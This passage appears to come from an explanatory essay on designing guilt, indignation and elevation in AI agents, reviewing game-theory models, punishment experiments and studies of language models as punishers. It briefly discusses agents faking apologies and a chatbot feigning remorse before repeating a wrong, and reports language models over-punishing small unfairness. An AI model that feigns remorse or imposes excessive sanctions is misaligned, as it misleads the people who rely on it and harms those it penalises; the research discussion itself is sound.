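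Guilty agents earn more with their own kind than defectors do with theirs. Two agents with non-social guilt earn 9 − 2 = 7 each, and two with social guilt earn 6.9 each, while two defectors earn 0. But a defector earns 18 from a partner with non-social guilt, far more than 7, so defection spreads. A defector always earns 0 from a partner with social guilt. Agents with social guilt earn more on average than defectors once they make up about 13% of a population in which the rest are defectors.

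Non-social guilt can still replace social guilt in a population with no defectors, because checking achieves nothing there and agents with non-social guilt save the 0.1 spent on it. Defectors can then exploit the unprotected population, and social guilt can spread again among the defectors. Cimpeanu and colleagues found this cycle whenever both costs were low enough.

Unconditional cooperators can also replace agents with social guilt. A cooperator earns 8 against an agent with social guilt, while two agents with social guilt earn only 6.9 each, because a cooperator has nothing to feel guilty about. But a defector earns 20 from an unconditional cooperator in ten rounds. This helps explain why reforming agents were common over a much narrower range of guilt costs than the two-strategy condition allows. The cooperator's advantage over ten rounds is γ + γs − c. It is 1.1 here but only 0.1 if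 guilt costs 1.1 and checking is free, so a guilt cost just above the cost of cooperating slows the spread of unconditional cooperators.

### How the network changes the result

Cimpeanu and colleagues tested the six strategies in three kinds of population. In a well-mixed population, every agent can meet every other. In a lattice, agents occupy a grid and interact only with their four nearest neighbours. In a scale-free network, most agents have few connections and a few, called hubs, have many. In both the lattice and the scale-free network, agents copy only their neighbours.

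All games had ten rounds and a cooperation cost of 1. On the networks, each simulation ran for a million steps, and the researchers averaged the results over the last 100,000.

| Population | Agents | Benefit of cooperation = 2 | Benefit of cooperation = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 100 | social guilt peaks at a guilt cost of about 1 if the social cost is low; non-social guilt does not evolve | same pattern, with more cooperation |
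| Lattice | 900 | social guilt dominates at guilt costs from about 1 to 8 when the social cost is 0 or 0.1 | unconditional cooperators dominate over a wide range, and social guilt dominates at high guilt costs |
| Scale-free | 1,000 | similar to the lattice, with slightly less cooperation at a social cost of 0.5 | more cooperation than on the lattice over a wide range, and non-social guilt is common throughout |

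Cimpeanu and colleagues show the levels of cooperation only as curves. Cooperation was lowest in the well-mixed population and, when the benefit was 4, highest on the scale-free network. A population made up entirely of reforming agents with social guilt would cooperate in 90% of rounds, because each agent defects once per game.

Non-social guilt survived in moderate numbers on the lattice at social costs of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, when the guilt cost was neither very low nor very high. It never survived in the well-mixed population, where nothing keeps defectors away from the agents they exploit.

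Clustering can protect guilty agents from defectors. If the benefit is 4 and guilt costs 2, two agents with non-social guilt earn 25 each over ten rounds, while a defector facing one of them earns 36 and leaves it with −11. The defector therefore does better in a well-mixed population. On a lattice with agents with non-social guilt in one half and defectors in the other, a guilty agent on the border has three guilty neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so it earns 3 × 25 − 11 = 64. The defector across the border has only one guilty neighbour and earns 36. The defector is therefore more likely to copy the guilty agent than the other way round.

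The protection is incomplete. A single defector surrounded by four guilty agents would earn 144, and its neighbours would tend to copy it. As they did, it would run out of agents to exploit. The protection also fails if the benefit of cooperation is only 2, because the guilty agent on the border then earns 10 while the defector earns 18, and the border moves in the defectors' favour.

Neighbours can also protect agents with non-social guilt from exploitation. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that guilty agents often survived alongside unconditional cooperators and other guilty agents. They attribute the success of non-social guilt on scale-free networks to similar clusters around hubs, which earlier research had found among cooperators. An agent's score is the sum of its payoffs from games with all its neighbours, so a hub surrounded by cooperative partners scores highly and other agents imitate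 it. The main evidence about clusters comes from typical runs that the researchers selected because several strategies had survived, so it is better evidence of how strategies coexist than of how often they do.

Networks also support cooperation without guilt, because unconditional cooperators can form clusters too. Guilt should therefore not be credited with all the cooperation on a lattice where cooperators dominate. To measure what guilt contributes, a designer would need to run the same network with only unconditional cooperators and defectors. Cimpeanu and colleagues mark the level of cooperation that the network produces by itself on some of their plots for scale-free networks.

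### Seeing guilt and faking it

Social guilt works only if agents can tell whether a partner is guilty. In *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues mention signs of guilt in people, such as frowning or avoiding eye contact. A trading program shows no such signs. The model represents the difficulty of detecting guilt as a single cost, and an agent that pays it always learns correctly whether its partner is guilty.

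In the ten-round game with a benefit of 2 and a guilt cost of 2, agents with social guilt compete successfully with defectors in a well-mixed population only if the social cost is below about 0.64. Above that, the losses from constantly checking on defectors outweigh the gains from cooperating with other guilty agents.

Another problem arises when two agents with social guilt both defect in the first round. Each should register guilt only if the other does, so the rule is satisfied whether both register it or neither does. The payoff matrix is based on the assumption that both do, and they go on to cooperate. A programmer would have to make this happen, for example by having each agent announce that it will accept the penalty for its guilt if the other does too.

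Such an announcement might be false. The model includes agents that show guilt and go on defecting, but they incur the full guilt cost each time. With a guilt cost of 0.5, an agent with non-social guilt that never reforms would earn 18 − 5 = 13 from a partner with social guilt, more than the 8.4 that two reforming agents with social guilt would earn from each other. With a guilt cost of 2, it would end up with 18 − 20 = −2. A high enough guilt cost therefore deters this pretence.

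Social guilt does not deter an agent that can fake guilt without lowering its own payoff. Such an agent would defect in the first round, appear sorry, and then earn 2 in each of the nine remaining rounds while its partner cooperated. Its total of 18 is what an open defector earns against an agent with non-social guilt. If guilt can be faked this way, social guilt protects an agent no better than non-social guilt and reduces its payoff more.

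### Mistakes and costly apologies

The agents also never defect by accident, so an agent that tries to cooperate never does wrong, and every guilty strategy that reforms begins with a deliberate defection. This is an odd picture of conscience, since people often feel guilty about lapses they didn't intend.

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models such lapses, along with fake apologies. In each round, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner earns 0. In most simulations, each agent does the opposite of what it intends in 1% of rounds, and each round has a 95% chance of being followed by another, for an average of 20 rounds.

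Agents using the grim trigger strategy cooperate until their partner defects, then defect for the rest of the game, so one accidental defection permanently ends cooperation between two such agents. Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone agents follow the same strategy but apologise after defecting by accident and forgive partners who apologise. Fakers defect whenever they can and also apologise, and some of their apologies succeed.

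Deducting points for each apology helps separate guilt-prone agents from fakers, because fakers apologise far more often. A guilt-prone agent defects by accident about once in 100 rounds, while a faker intends to defect in every round. If each apology deducts 0.4 points, guilt-prone agents playing each other lose an average of 0.004 per round, while a faker loses nearly 0.4 per round for as long as its partner believes it. If every fake apology succeeded, the faker would earn about 3 points per round before deductions, so the deduction would have to be about 1 to bring its earnings down to the 2 that guilt-prone agents earn with each other. When some fake apologies fail, a much smaller deduction is enough, because a partner that stops believing the faker defects for the rest of the game.

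Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations from different starting populations for each setting and counted how often guilt-proneness took over instead of defection. When 95% of fake apologies succeeded, guilt-proneness did best if apologising reduced an agent's payoff by 0.4. When 90% succeeded, the best reduction was 0.2. When fewer succeeded, any reduction made guilt-proneness less likely to take over, because it mostly hurt the agents whose apologies were genuine. Reducing only the fakers' payoffs further always helped, but this requires some ability to tell who is faking.

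A costly apology thus makes up for an inability to read a partner's intentions, and agents need it less as they get better at reading them. But no apology, however costly, guarantees cooperation. Unconditional defection was always stable once the whole population had adopted it, because a lone guilt-prone agent would have nobody to cooperate with.

The grim trigger also competes with guilt. When Rosenstock and O'Connor added it to the simulations, it helped guilt-prone agents if apologising reduced their payoff only slightly, because it limited the number of defectors and fakers. If apologising reduced their payoff a lot, the grim trigger did so well that guilt-proneness took over less often. Cimpeanu and colleagues include no strategy that begins by cooperating and retaliates without guilt. Their results therefore show that social guilt can beat defection, but not that it is better than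 simple retaliation.

An agent with social guilt could also mistake a partner of the same kind for a guiltless one. It would then keep defecting without guilt, and its partner, seeing no guilt, would do the same. Both would earn 0 before costs, instead of the 6.9 each could have had. An agent could avoid this by registering guilt for its own defection whoever its partner was, while refusing to cooperate further until the partner made a credible apology.

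### Thresholds between the extremes

Cimpeanu and colleagues consider only two guilt thresholds. Emotional agents register guilt after one wrong, and unemotional agents never do. Pereira and colleagues also tested intermediate thresholds, under which an agent defects several times before it takes a penalty and starts cooperating. Two such agents with a threshold of G defect for G + 1 rounds and then cooperate for the rest of the game.

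A higher threshold leaves fewer rounds in which to recover the cost of guilt. With ten rounds, c = 1 and b = 2, the upper limit on the guilt cost is 9 − G:

| Threshold | Guilt costs at which reforming agents hold their own | Rounds in which a reformed pair cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 to 6 | 6 of 10 |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | 4 of 10 |
| 8 | none | 1 of 10 |

So the result does not depend on agents reforming after a single wrong, although slower reform leaves less time for cooperation. Pereira and colleagues tested one intermediate threshold at a time. They did not test populations that mix quick and slow reformers, where a slow reformer could keep exploiting a partner that has already reformed.

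### What an apology could cost a machine

Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved in Cimpeanu and colleagues' research, told Science News that simulations rest on many assumptions and that no single study can support strong conclusions. She also doubts that the simulated penalties for guilt would carry over easily to real AI systems. For a present-day chatbot, she says, "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". Unless people can see how the system works inside, it could feign remorse and then do the same thing again.

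A program could put down a deposit and lose part of it after each wrong. In the evolutionary models, such a loss matters because other agents are less likely to copy a strategy that earns less. A real program that loses money doesn't automatically change or become less common, so the loss would deter further wrongs only if the program took it into account when choosing, or if its operator corrected or withdrew it.

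Who receives the money also matters. The apologies in Pereira's models need not benefit the victim, and *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* treats them as honest expressions of guilt that signal a commitment to cooperate in future. The signal costs the guilty agent the same whether it destroys the money or pays the victim, but only paying the victim repairs the harm. Suppose A defects on a cooperating B in the game with a benefit of 2. A earns 2 and B loses 1, whereas each would have earned 1 if both had cooperated. If A destroys 2 units as a penance, A ends with 0 and B still has −1. If A pays the 2 units to B, A also ends with 0, but B has the 1 it would have earned from cooperation.

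Neither arrangement works on an agent that expects no further dealings with its victim. It does not need forgiveness, so it can take its gain and leave without apologising, unless someone else is willing to punish it.

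## How indignation makes people punish, and how to build and limit it in a machine

An agent that will never meet its victim again has little to fear from the victim, but a bystander may still punish it. Economists call it third-party punishment when someone who has lost nothing pays to penalise a wrong done to another person. Indignation would explain this behaviour, but self-interest would not, at least when nobody can reward the bystander for it.

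### What bystanders pay to punish

Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004), measured this behaviour among students in Zurich. In groups of three, player A received 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to player B, who had none. Player C had 50 points and could spend them to punish A, who lost 3 points for each point C spent. The players were anonymous and played only once, so C could gain neither money nor a reputation by punishing. C decided in advance how much to deduct for each amount that A might give.

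About 60% of the 22 C players punished A at each gift below 50. When A gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, which took 42 points from A. For every 10 points that A held back, A lost about 8.4 to punishment, so A still gained slightly by giving less.

In another experiment, 24 students each watched two others play a prisoner's dilemma. When one player defected and the other cooperated, 46% of the watchers punished the defector, who lost 10 points on average. When both players defected, only 21% punished, and each defector lost less than 2 points. People evidently judged the same act more harshly when it exploited somebody. A program that registered indignation at every defection would miss this difference.

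Fehr and Fischbacher also compared punishment by a player's own partner with punishment by someone from another pair. The figures below for outsiders cover cases where the punished player's partner had cooperated.

| | Own partner punishes | Outsider punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Share who punished a defector | 67% | 59% |
| Defector's average loss | 25.2 points | 9.3 points |
| Cooperator's average loss | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |

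Defecting gained a player 10 points. Punishment by a partner took away more than that, but punishment by an outsider took away less. When the partner cooperated, a defector averaged 30.7 points after the outsider's punishment, and a cooperator averaged 28.2. A second outsider punishing just as heavily would have lowered these averages to 21.5 and 26.5, leaving the defector worse off. Carpenter and Matthews point out in *Norm Enforcement* that third-party punishment could be weak in these games simply because there is only one outsider.

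People punish more readily in some places than in others. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, ran similar games in two Fijian villages and found the villagers much less willing to punish than American students. Most villagers accepted an offer of nothing in a game where they could have refused it. A designer therefore can't assume that the Zurich figures apply to people everywhere.

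These games also leave some doubt about whether anger causes the punishment. Students' answers to a questionnaire about their emotions matched the pattern of punishment, but Fehr and Fischbacher acknowledge that this doesn't prove the emotions caused it. Deciding in advance may also have dulled the students' feelings. Even among outsiders who had defected in their own game, 40% paid to punish someone else for exploiting a cooperator.

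### Whether bystanders are angry about the wrong itself

A woman who hears that a company cheated her brother may be angry because cheating is wrong, or because he is her brother. *Anger at unfairness* (Batson, Kennedy and colleagues, 2007) argues that researchers have often confused the two. It uses "moral outrage" only for anger at the violation of a moral standard, "personal anger" for anger at harm to oneself, and "empathic anger" for anger at harm to someone one cares about.

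Asking people how angry they are can't show which of the three kinds of anger they feel, because all three may feel alike. *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?* (2010) proposes varying the cause of the anger instead. In its experiment, either the participant or a stranger was left out, by a fair or an unfair procedure. If people feel moral outrage, they should be angrier when the stranger is excluded unfairly than when the stranger is excluded fairly. There is some evidence that anger depends heavily on who the victim is. Japanese students who read about an abduction reported considerable anger when the victim was Japanese, but not when the victim was Slovenian.

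Landmann and Hess (2016), in *What elicits third-party anger?*, defend moral outrage. They gave 138 visitors to a Berlin university a newspaper article about an elderly couple who had invested on a bank adviser's recommendation. In some versions, the adviser knew the fund was risky and took a bonus for selling it. In others, even experts had not known about the risk. Independently of this, the couple either lost a lot of money or eventually got it all back.

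On a scale from 1 to 5, readers' anger averaged 3.24 when the adviser was dishonest and 2.39 when he was not. Readers felt more compassion when the couple lost money, but the difference in anger was not statistically significant. Students in a follow-up study responded similarly to the same article. But when they read about researchers who had tested an ineffective drug, they were angrier if the drug was for high blood pressure than for wrinkles. This effect of harm was no longer statistically significant once Landmann and Hess controlled for how close readers felt to the patients, so empathic anger may have contributed to it.

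These results conflict with the rule that multiplies responsibility by harm. If A tries to cheat B and fails, B loses nothing and the rule gives C an indignation of zero. But human readers were angry at the dishonest adviser even when the couple recovered their money. A closer model would give the broken norm its own weight and add a term for harm. Indignation would then also differ from guilt, which in Zhu and colleagues' experiment depended mainly on how badly the victim was hurt.

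Anger and punishment did not always go together either. Landmann and Hess asked readers to choose between hypothetical payments. In the harshest option, the reader would give up €60 of their own money to leave the wrongdoer with nothing instead of €120. The visitors punished the dishonest adviser more, but differences in their anger did not explain why. In the drug story, anger did explain why students punished researchers who had falsified results. It makes sense for a machine to calculate indignation and the penalty separately, so that a serious but harmless attempt can trigger a warning without a large fine.

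### Punishing to impress, and punishing the generous

Bystanders may also gain from punishing outside the laboratory. Jordan and colleagues (2016) argued that punishing a stranger's selfishness can signal that the punisher is trustworthy. In their experiments, people entrusted more money to those who had paid to punish, and the punishers did return more. Punishing was a weaker signal when the bystander could have helped the victim instead. *People judge third-party anger as a signal of moral character* (Shen, Anderson and Pizarro, 2025) applies a similar idea to the anger itself.

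This motive can be useful in people because it gives them a reason to enforce norms when nobody pays them to. It would be a fault in a machine that learned from human approval, which might denounce wrongdoing more harshly in front of an audience or choose a visible penalty over a quiet repair. An engineer could test for this by presenting the same wrong with and without observers and comparing the responses.

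Some people punish those who behave well. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 16 groups of participants around the world play a game in which they contributed to a common fund and could then pay to punish one another. In some places, players punished generous contributors about as much as stingy ones, and punishment could fail to improve cooperation. These punishers belonged to the same group as their targets, so some may have been taking revenge for earlier punishment. But 15% of the outsiders in Fehr and Fischbacher's study punished a cooperator even though they had nothing to avenge.

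An agent that learned when to punish by imitating people could pick up this habit. In the running example, it might penalise A, who sent B the promised 8 units, because A's generosity made other agents look bad. A simple safeguard is to require the agent, before every penalty, to identify a norm that the target broke and someone harmed or put at risk, and only then let it consider how strong its indignation is.

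### Inequality as a substitute for indignation

Economists have tried to express the motive for punishment in a utility formula. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) assume that people dislike unequal payoffs, an idea that researchers have also used to train learning agents. For C, their formula is:

utility = C's payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead of C) − β × (average amount by which C is ahead of others)

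Each average includes all the other players, counting zero for any player to whom the comparison does not apply. Alpha (α) measures how much C dislikes being behind, and beta (β) measures how much C dislikes being ahead. Beta is normally no larger than alpha.

In the running example, A has kept all 10 units and B has nothing. Suppose C has 5 units and can pay 1 to remove 3 from A. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, C's options are:

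| C pays | A has | B has | C has | C's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 |

C pays 2 and leaves A with 4, which is 2 less than A would have had by keeping its promise. C stops there because its own holdings are close to A's, not because the punishment fits the wrong. C would do the same if A had promised nothing and could not have helped B.

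If C instead had 12 units, it would have more than both A and B, and paying to punish A would widen the gap between C and A. C would therefore never punish A, however badly A had treated B.

Fehr and Fischbacher's results show the same weakness. When both players in the prisoner's dilemma defected, each had 25 points and the watcher had 40. The formula predicts no punishment, but 21% of watchers punished. It does correctly predict that victims punish more than outsiders, because each unit that A keeps from B widens the gap between A and B by 2 but the gap between A and an outsider by only 1.

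### Anger as frustration plus blame

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, start from disappointed expectations instead. People become frustrated when they get less than they expected and can no longer make up the difference:

frustration = payoff expected at the start − best payoff still available

If the result is negative, frustration is zero. A frustrated person then wants to hurt whoever is to blame:

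utility = own payoff − anger sensitivity × blame × other person's payoff

Blame can't exceed frustration. With several people to blame, the formula subtracts a separate term for each.

Suppose Ann can offer Bob a fair split, worth 2 to each, or a greedy one, worth 3 to her and 1 to him. Bob can reject the greedy split, which leaves both with nothing. If he was certain Ann would offer the fair split, the greedy one frustrates him by 2 − 1 = 1. By rejecting it, he loses 1 and Ann loses 3, so he rejects it if his sensitivity is above one third.

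If Bob had thought a greedy offer as likely as a fair one and planned to accept either, he would have expected 1.5. His frustration at a greedy offer would then be only 0.5, and he would reject it only if his sensitivity was above two thirds. If he had been certain of a greedy offer, he would not be frustrated. A person can therefore avoid punishment by leading others to expect little, just as they can avoid simple guilt.

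Bob's anger can benefit him even if he never acts on it. If Ann knows that he would reject a greedy offer, she makes a fair one, and Bob gets 2 instead of 1. Battigalli and colleagues show that in two-player games like this one, where one player moves and the other responds, an angry responder does at least as well in material terms as a calm one. But a greedy offer that Bob accepts can also be an equilibrium, because he has no reason to be angry if he expected the greedy offer.

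The three versions of the model differ in how they assign blame:

- Under simple anger, a frustrated person is hostile to everyone. A handyman who hits his own thumb might take it out on his apprentice.
- Under anger from blaming behaviour, the person blames others only for choices that left them worse off. The handyman leaves the apprentice alone, because the apprentice did nothing.
- Under anger from blaming intentions, the person also considers what others meant to do. Suppose Bob believes that Ann planned to be greedy with a probability of only one quarter and expected him to accept. He blames her for 0.25 instead of 1, and rejects her offer only if his sensitivity is above 1.33.

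A designer has good reason to avoid simple anger. The evidence for it is mixed even in people. In one experiment where the target had little or no responsibility, unmet expectations made people feel bad but did not change how they treated others.

None of the three versions, as written, captures indignation. Battigalli and colleagues define frustration by a person's own payoff. C has lost nothing, so its frustration and blame are both zero and it never punishes A, whatever its sensitivity. The inequality formula makes C react to A, but for the wrong reason. The anger formula has the right structure, with an expectation, a shortfall and someone to blame, but it measures C's loss instead of the victim's.

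The obvious fix is to calculate frustration and blame from B's payoff. B expected 8 and received nothing, and A could have provided all 8, so C blames A for 8. This gives C a reason to punish a wrong done to someone else, but no reason to stop. The blame stays at 8 while C punishes, so each unit C spends brings the same satisfaction as the last. If C's sensitivity is above 1/24, C will keep punishing until A has nothing left or C runs out of units.

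### How much C should remove from A

A better rule limits C's interest to what A gained by its wrong. A has 10 units and would have had 6 if it had kept its promise, so its wrongful gain is 4. Suppose C values each unit of that gain removed at a weight w, and places no value on removing anything more. Spending 1 unit removes 3, so C's benefit is:

3w − 1

C punishes if w is above one third. It stops after spending 1⅓ units, which removes A's gain of 4 and leaves A with the 6 it would have had without cheating. If C could spend only whole units, a second payment would remove the last unit of A's gain and 2 units that A had not gained by cheating. A strict limit would rule out that payment and leave A with 7.

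The limit fails when several agents apply it independently, because penalties that are each proportionate can add up to a disproportionate total. If C and another watcher, D, each remove 4, A loses 8 and ends with 2. With a third watcher, A would lose everything. The agents therefore need a shared record of penalties, and each must reduce its own penalty by the amount others have already taken.

A shared record creates the opposite problem. If w is 0.5, removing the whole gain is worth 2 to C, but C spends 1⅓ to do it. If D does it instead, C gets the full 2 without spending anything. C and D are each better off if the other acts, so both may wait and A may go unpunished. Assigning each case to one watcher at random would avoid both problems.

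Removing exactly the gain deters A only if C catches every broken promise. If C catches half of them, A still gains 2 on average by cheating. Removing 8 each time C catches A would take away that incentive, but it would partly punish A for wrongs that nobody had detected. Better detection would be fairer, where possible.

C's penalty does not help B. It leaves A with 6, B with nothing and C with a loss of 1⅓. If C instead persuaded A to send the 4 units late, A would also end with 6, but B would have its 8 and C would have spent nothing. Many people prefer to help the victim. In a dictator game where observers could punish the divider, compensate the recipient or do both, about 40% did both, 32% only compensated and 6% only punished.

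### Language models as third parties

Researchers have also put language models in C's position. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four models: GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, each time giving it the age, gender and psychological test scores of a different human participant, for a total of 4,068 simulated participants.

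In each of 60 rounds, the participant saw one player divide 30 points with another. The divisions ranged from 15:15 to 20:10. The participant had 10 points and could either accept the division or pay a price of 0 to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

Liu and colleagues asked participants to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how strongly aroused, after seeing the division and again after deciding. The scales ran from −100 to 100 and did not name specific emotions. After unfair divisions, all four models gave ratings that were, on average, 19 to 48 points more unpleasant than people's.

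People punished more as divisions became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped when the division changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high. The table shows how emotion and cost were related to punishment. A positive figure for cost means that higher costs went with more punishment.

| | Correlation between unpleasant feeling and punishment | Influence of cost |
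|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| o3-mini | 0.73 | −0.23 |

The correlations are for unfair divisions and control for the cost of punishing. To estimate the influence of that cost, Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision and measured how much the cost contributed to its predictions. The reasoning models responded to cost more like people than the other two models did, but their emotion ratings correlated much more strongly with punishment than people's did. GPT-3.5, unlike people, punished more when punishment was more expensive.

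Correlations can't show whether the ratings influenced the decisions, so Liu and colleagues also ran the game without the ratings. Both people and models punished less in this version. Rating emotions increased punishment more in GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than in people, and by about the same amount in o3-mini as in people. Some people instead solved a maths problem on the same kind of grid. They punished less than those who had rated their emotions, so using the grid did not by itself explain the effect.

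Liu and colleagues call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models, but the experiment shows only that asking the model for a rating changed its decisions. A model's answer depends on the text before it, including its own earlier answers, so once it has rated an unfair division at −80, accepting that division may fit the text less well than punishing it. The experiment does not show that a similar emotional state affects the model's decisions when nobody asks for a rating. Testing that would require measuring or altering the model's internal activations.

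The weak effect of cost is also easy to misread, because the points were worth only 0.01 yuan each to the people and nothing to the models. An assistant spending its user's money would be in a similar position to the models, since the user would bear the cost of any punishment. An engineer could require the assistant to get the user's consent first.

The game also makes over-punishment hard to avoid. In a 16:14 division, the divider has taken 1 point more than an equal share, but punishment removes all 16. A person who thinks the division slightly unfair can only overreact or do nothing. The models mostly overreacted. They might do better with a sliding scale of punishments, but the result is a good reason not to give a model a single severe sanction and rely on the model to use it rarely.

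Newer models have replaced all four, so the figures are weak evidence of how current systems would behave. An engineer could still use the method before deployment, varying the severity of a wrong and the price of punishing it, with and without a question about feelings, to check that the model's penalties rise gradually with severity. It would also be sensible to leave such questions out of any prompt that asks a model to decide on a sanction.

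### Punishment in a society of language-model agents

A population of punishers raises other problems. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) simulated eight agents run by Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The agents ate out in two groups of four, and each group split its bill equally. An agent cooperated by ordering a cheap meal and defected by ordering an expensive one that the others helped pay for.

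The researchers gave each agent one of four strategies, which they took from an older mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson:

| Strategy | Orders | Punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-going cooperator | cheap meals | nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | cheap meals | defectors |
| Moralist | cheap meals | defectors, and agents that fail to punish |
| Reluctant cooperator | expensive meals until punished, then cheap ones | nobody |

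After each meal, agents could copy a more successful agent's strategy, using the same formula as the evolutionary models of guilt. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each, testing two starting populations under three punishment rules. When the language model decided how much agents lost through punishment, reluctant cooperators took over both populations. When punished agents lost three or six times as much as their punishers, moralists and cooperator-punishers displaced them.

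The simulations suggest that the size of a sanction matters more than agents' willingness to impose one. But each condition had only one run, copying was partly random, and the researchers call the findings preliminary. The population also contained no agents that would keep defecting after being punished.

The agents had no counterpart to indignation. They correctly followed instructions about whom to punish. The study therefore tests whether a language model can carry out a punishment strategy and whether such strategies spread, not whether a model would punish without being told to.

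Moralists would be dangerous in a society where evidence is uncertain. Suppose C declines to punish A because it suspects that the network lost the transfer. A moralist that is sure of A's guilt would punish C for failing to act. C and every other careful agent could avoid this by punishing A despite their doubts. As Boyd and Richerson put it in their title, punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "or anything else", since agents that punish non-punishers can enforce a bad norm as firmly as a good one. An agent should therefore never face a penalty merely for declining to punish.

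### Choosing a response and limiting it

Indignation does not have to lead to a penalty. C has at least five possible responses, which differ in how much damage they do if C has misjudged A:

| Response | What C does | Harm if A is innocent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | tells A what seems wrong and asks for repair | small, as A can explain | address A privately and describe the act |
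| Refusal | declines to help with the wrongful act | delay to a legitimate task | refuse that act, not everything A asks |
| Reporting | sends the evidence to someone with authority | an investigation of A | separate facts from guesses |
| Withdrawal | stops dealing with A | loss of future business | set an end date and protect essential services |
| Penalty | removes units from A | a direct loss | require strong proof, a cap and human approval |

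Protest is usually the best place to start, because it can lead the offender to repair the harm and can reveal new information, with almost no loss to either side. If A forgot its promise, a reminder may be enough. The protest should be private at first. Participants in Haidt and Sabini's film experiment wanted offenders humiliated, but a machine has no need to satisfy that wish. The protest should also describe the act ("B has not received the 8 units you promised") instead of condemning A's character.

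A machine should refuse only the part of a request that is wrong. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write a letter that falsely tells a tenant she has no right to her deposit. The assistant can refuse and offer to write an accurate letter instead. If it also refused to help the landlord book a plumber, the tenant might be left without hot water. Withdrawal has a similar risk, especially when many copies of the same program withdraw at once. A customer turned away by one shop is inconvenienced, but he could be left without food if the same program ran every shop in town.

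Reporting moves the decision to someone better placed to investigate, but a false report can do serious harm. The report should include what the program observed, what it inferred and what else could explain the facts. It should not include an indignation score. Liu and colleagues found that people punished more after rating their own emotions, so drawing a reviewer's attention to anger could make them harsher without improving the evidence.

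A penalty needs a standard of proof, and the right standard depends on how much worse it is to punish the innocent than to let the guilty go. If taking a unit from an innocent agent is k times as bad as leaving a wrongful unit with a guilty one, C should act only when the probability of guilt exceeds:

k / (k + 1)

The probability must be above 50% with k at 1 and above 90% with k at 9. In the earlier case where B received nothing and the network lost one transfer in ten, the probability that A was to blame was 81%, so C could protest or report but could not impose a penalty under the stricter standard.

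A penalty reduced to match the probability of guilt, like indignation scaled the same way, would be too mild if A is guilty and too harsh if A was just unlucky. C should therefore check A's balance before acting.

Mistaken penalties can also start a feud. If C spends 1 unit to remove 3 from an innocent A, A may register personal anger and spend 1 to remove 3 from C. Each has then lost 4 units and has a new grievance. A rule against penalising an agent for imposing a penalty would prevent this, provided A has another way to complain.

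A person should decide whether to impose sanctions with real consequences, such as freezing an account, dismissing a worker or reporting someone to the police. A program may still need to act first in an emergency. If a bank's program detects a transfer of a pensioner's savings to an account linked to fraud, it can delay the transfer and alert a member of staff. The delay protects the pensioner, and staff can lift it within minutes if the payment turns out to be legitimate.

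Human approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer sees only the program's conclusion and accepts it every time. The reviewer needs the evidence, A's reply and the authority to reject the penalty. Making the penalty reversible also helps. C's operator can hold the disputed 4 units instead of destroying them, then return them to A if A's explanation proves true or give them to B if it does not.

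## What elevation changes in people, and how a machine could use it

An agent with a counterpart to elevation might do more good than its rules require. Testing whether elevation has this effect on people is hard, because touching stories also put people in a good mood, and a good mood makes people more helpful by itself.

Algoe and Haidt found that people who felt elevation were more likely than people who felt joy or amusement to say they wanted to help others, improve themselves and imitate the person they had seen. *Observing prosociality and talent* summarises the results as linking elevation with relaxed muscles, and admiration with high energy, a faster heartbeat and a wish to succeed and be like the skilled person. But participants only reported their feelings and wishes, and nobody measured whether they acted on them.

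### Experiments that measured help

In one experiment by Simone Schnall, Jean Roper and Daniel Fessler (2010), 56 women at the University of Plymouth watched either an ocean documentary or a clip from *The Oprah Winfrey Show* in which musicians thanked the teachers who had mentored them. Those who saw the musicians were more likely to tick a box offering to take part in another study without pay. Ticking a box takes little effort, though, and people can change their minds later.

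A follow-up experiment with 32 women measured the work they did instead of what they promised to do, and added a group who watched the comedy *Fawlty Towers*. After the film, the experimenter pretended that a computer file would not open and told each woman that she could leave early with full course credit. As she got up, the experimenter asked whether she would do some boring maths problems for a different study, and said she could stop whenever she liked.

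| Film | Average time spent helping |
|---|---|
| Musicians thanking their teachers | 41 minutes |
| Comedy | 24 minutes |
| Ocean documentary | 20 minutes |

The gap between the musicians and the documentary is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The groups averaged fewer than 11 women each, so the true effect is probably smaller. The time a woman spent helping correlated 0.49 with her ratings of elevation and 0.29 with her rating of happiness. With so few participants, the difference between those correlations could easily be due to chance.

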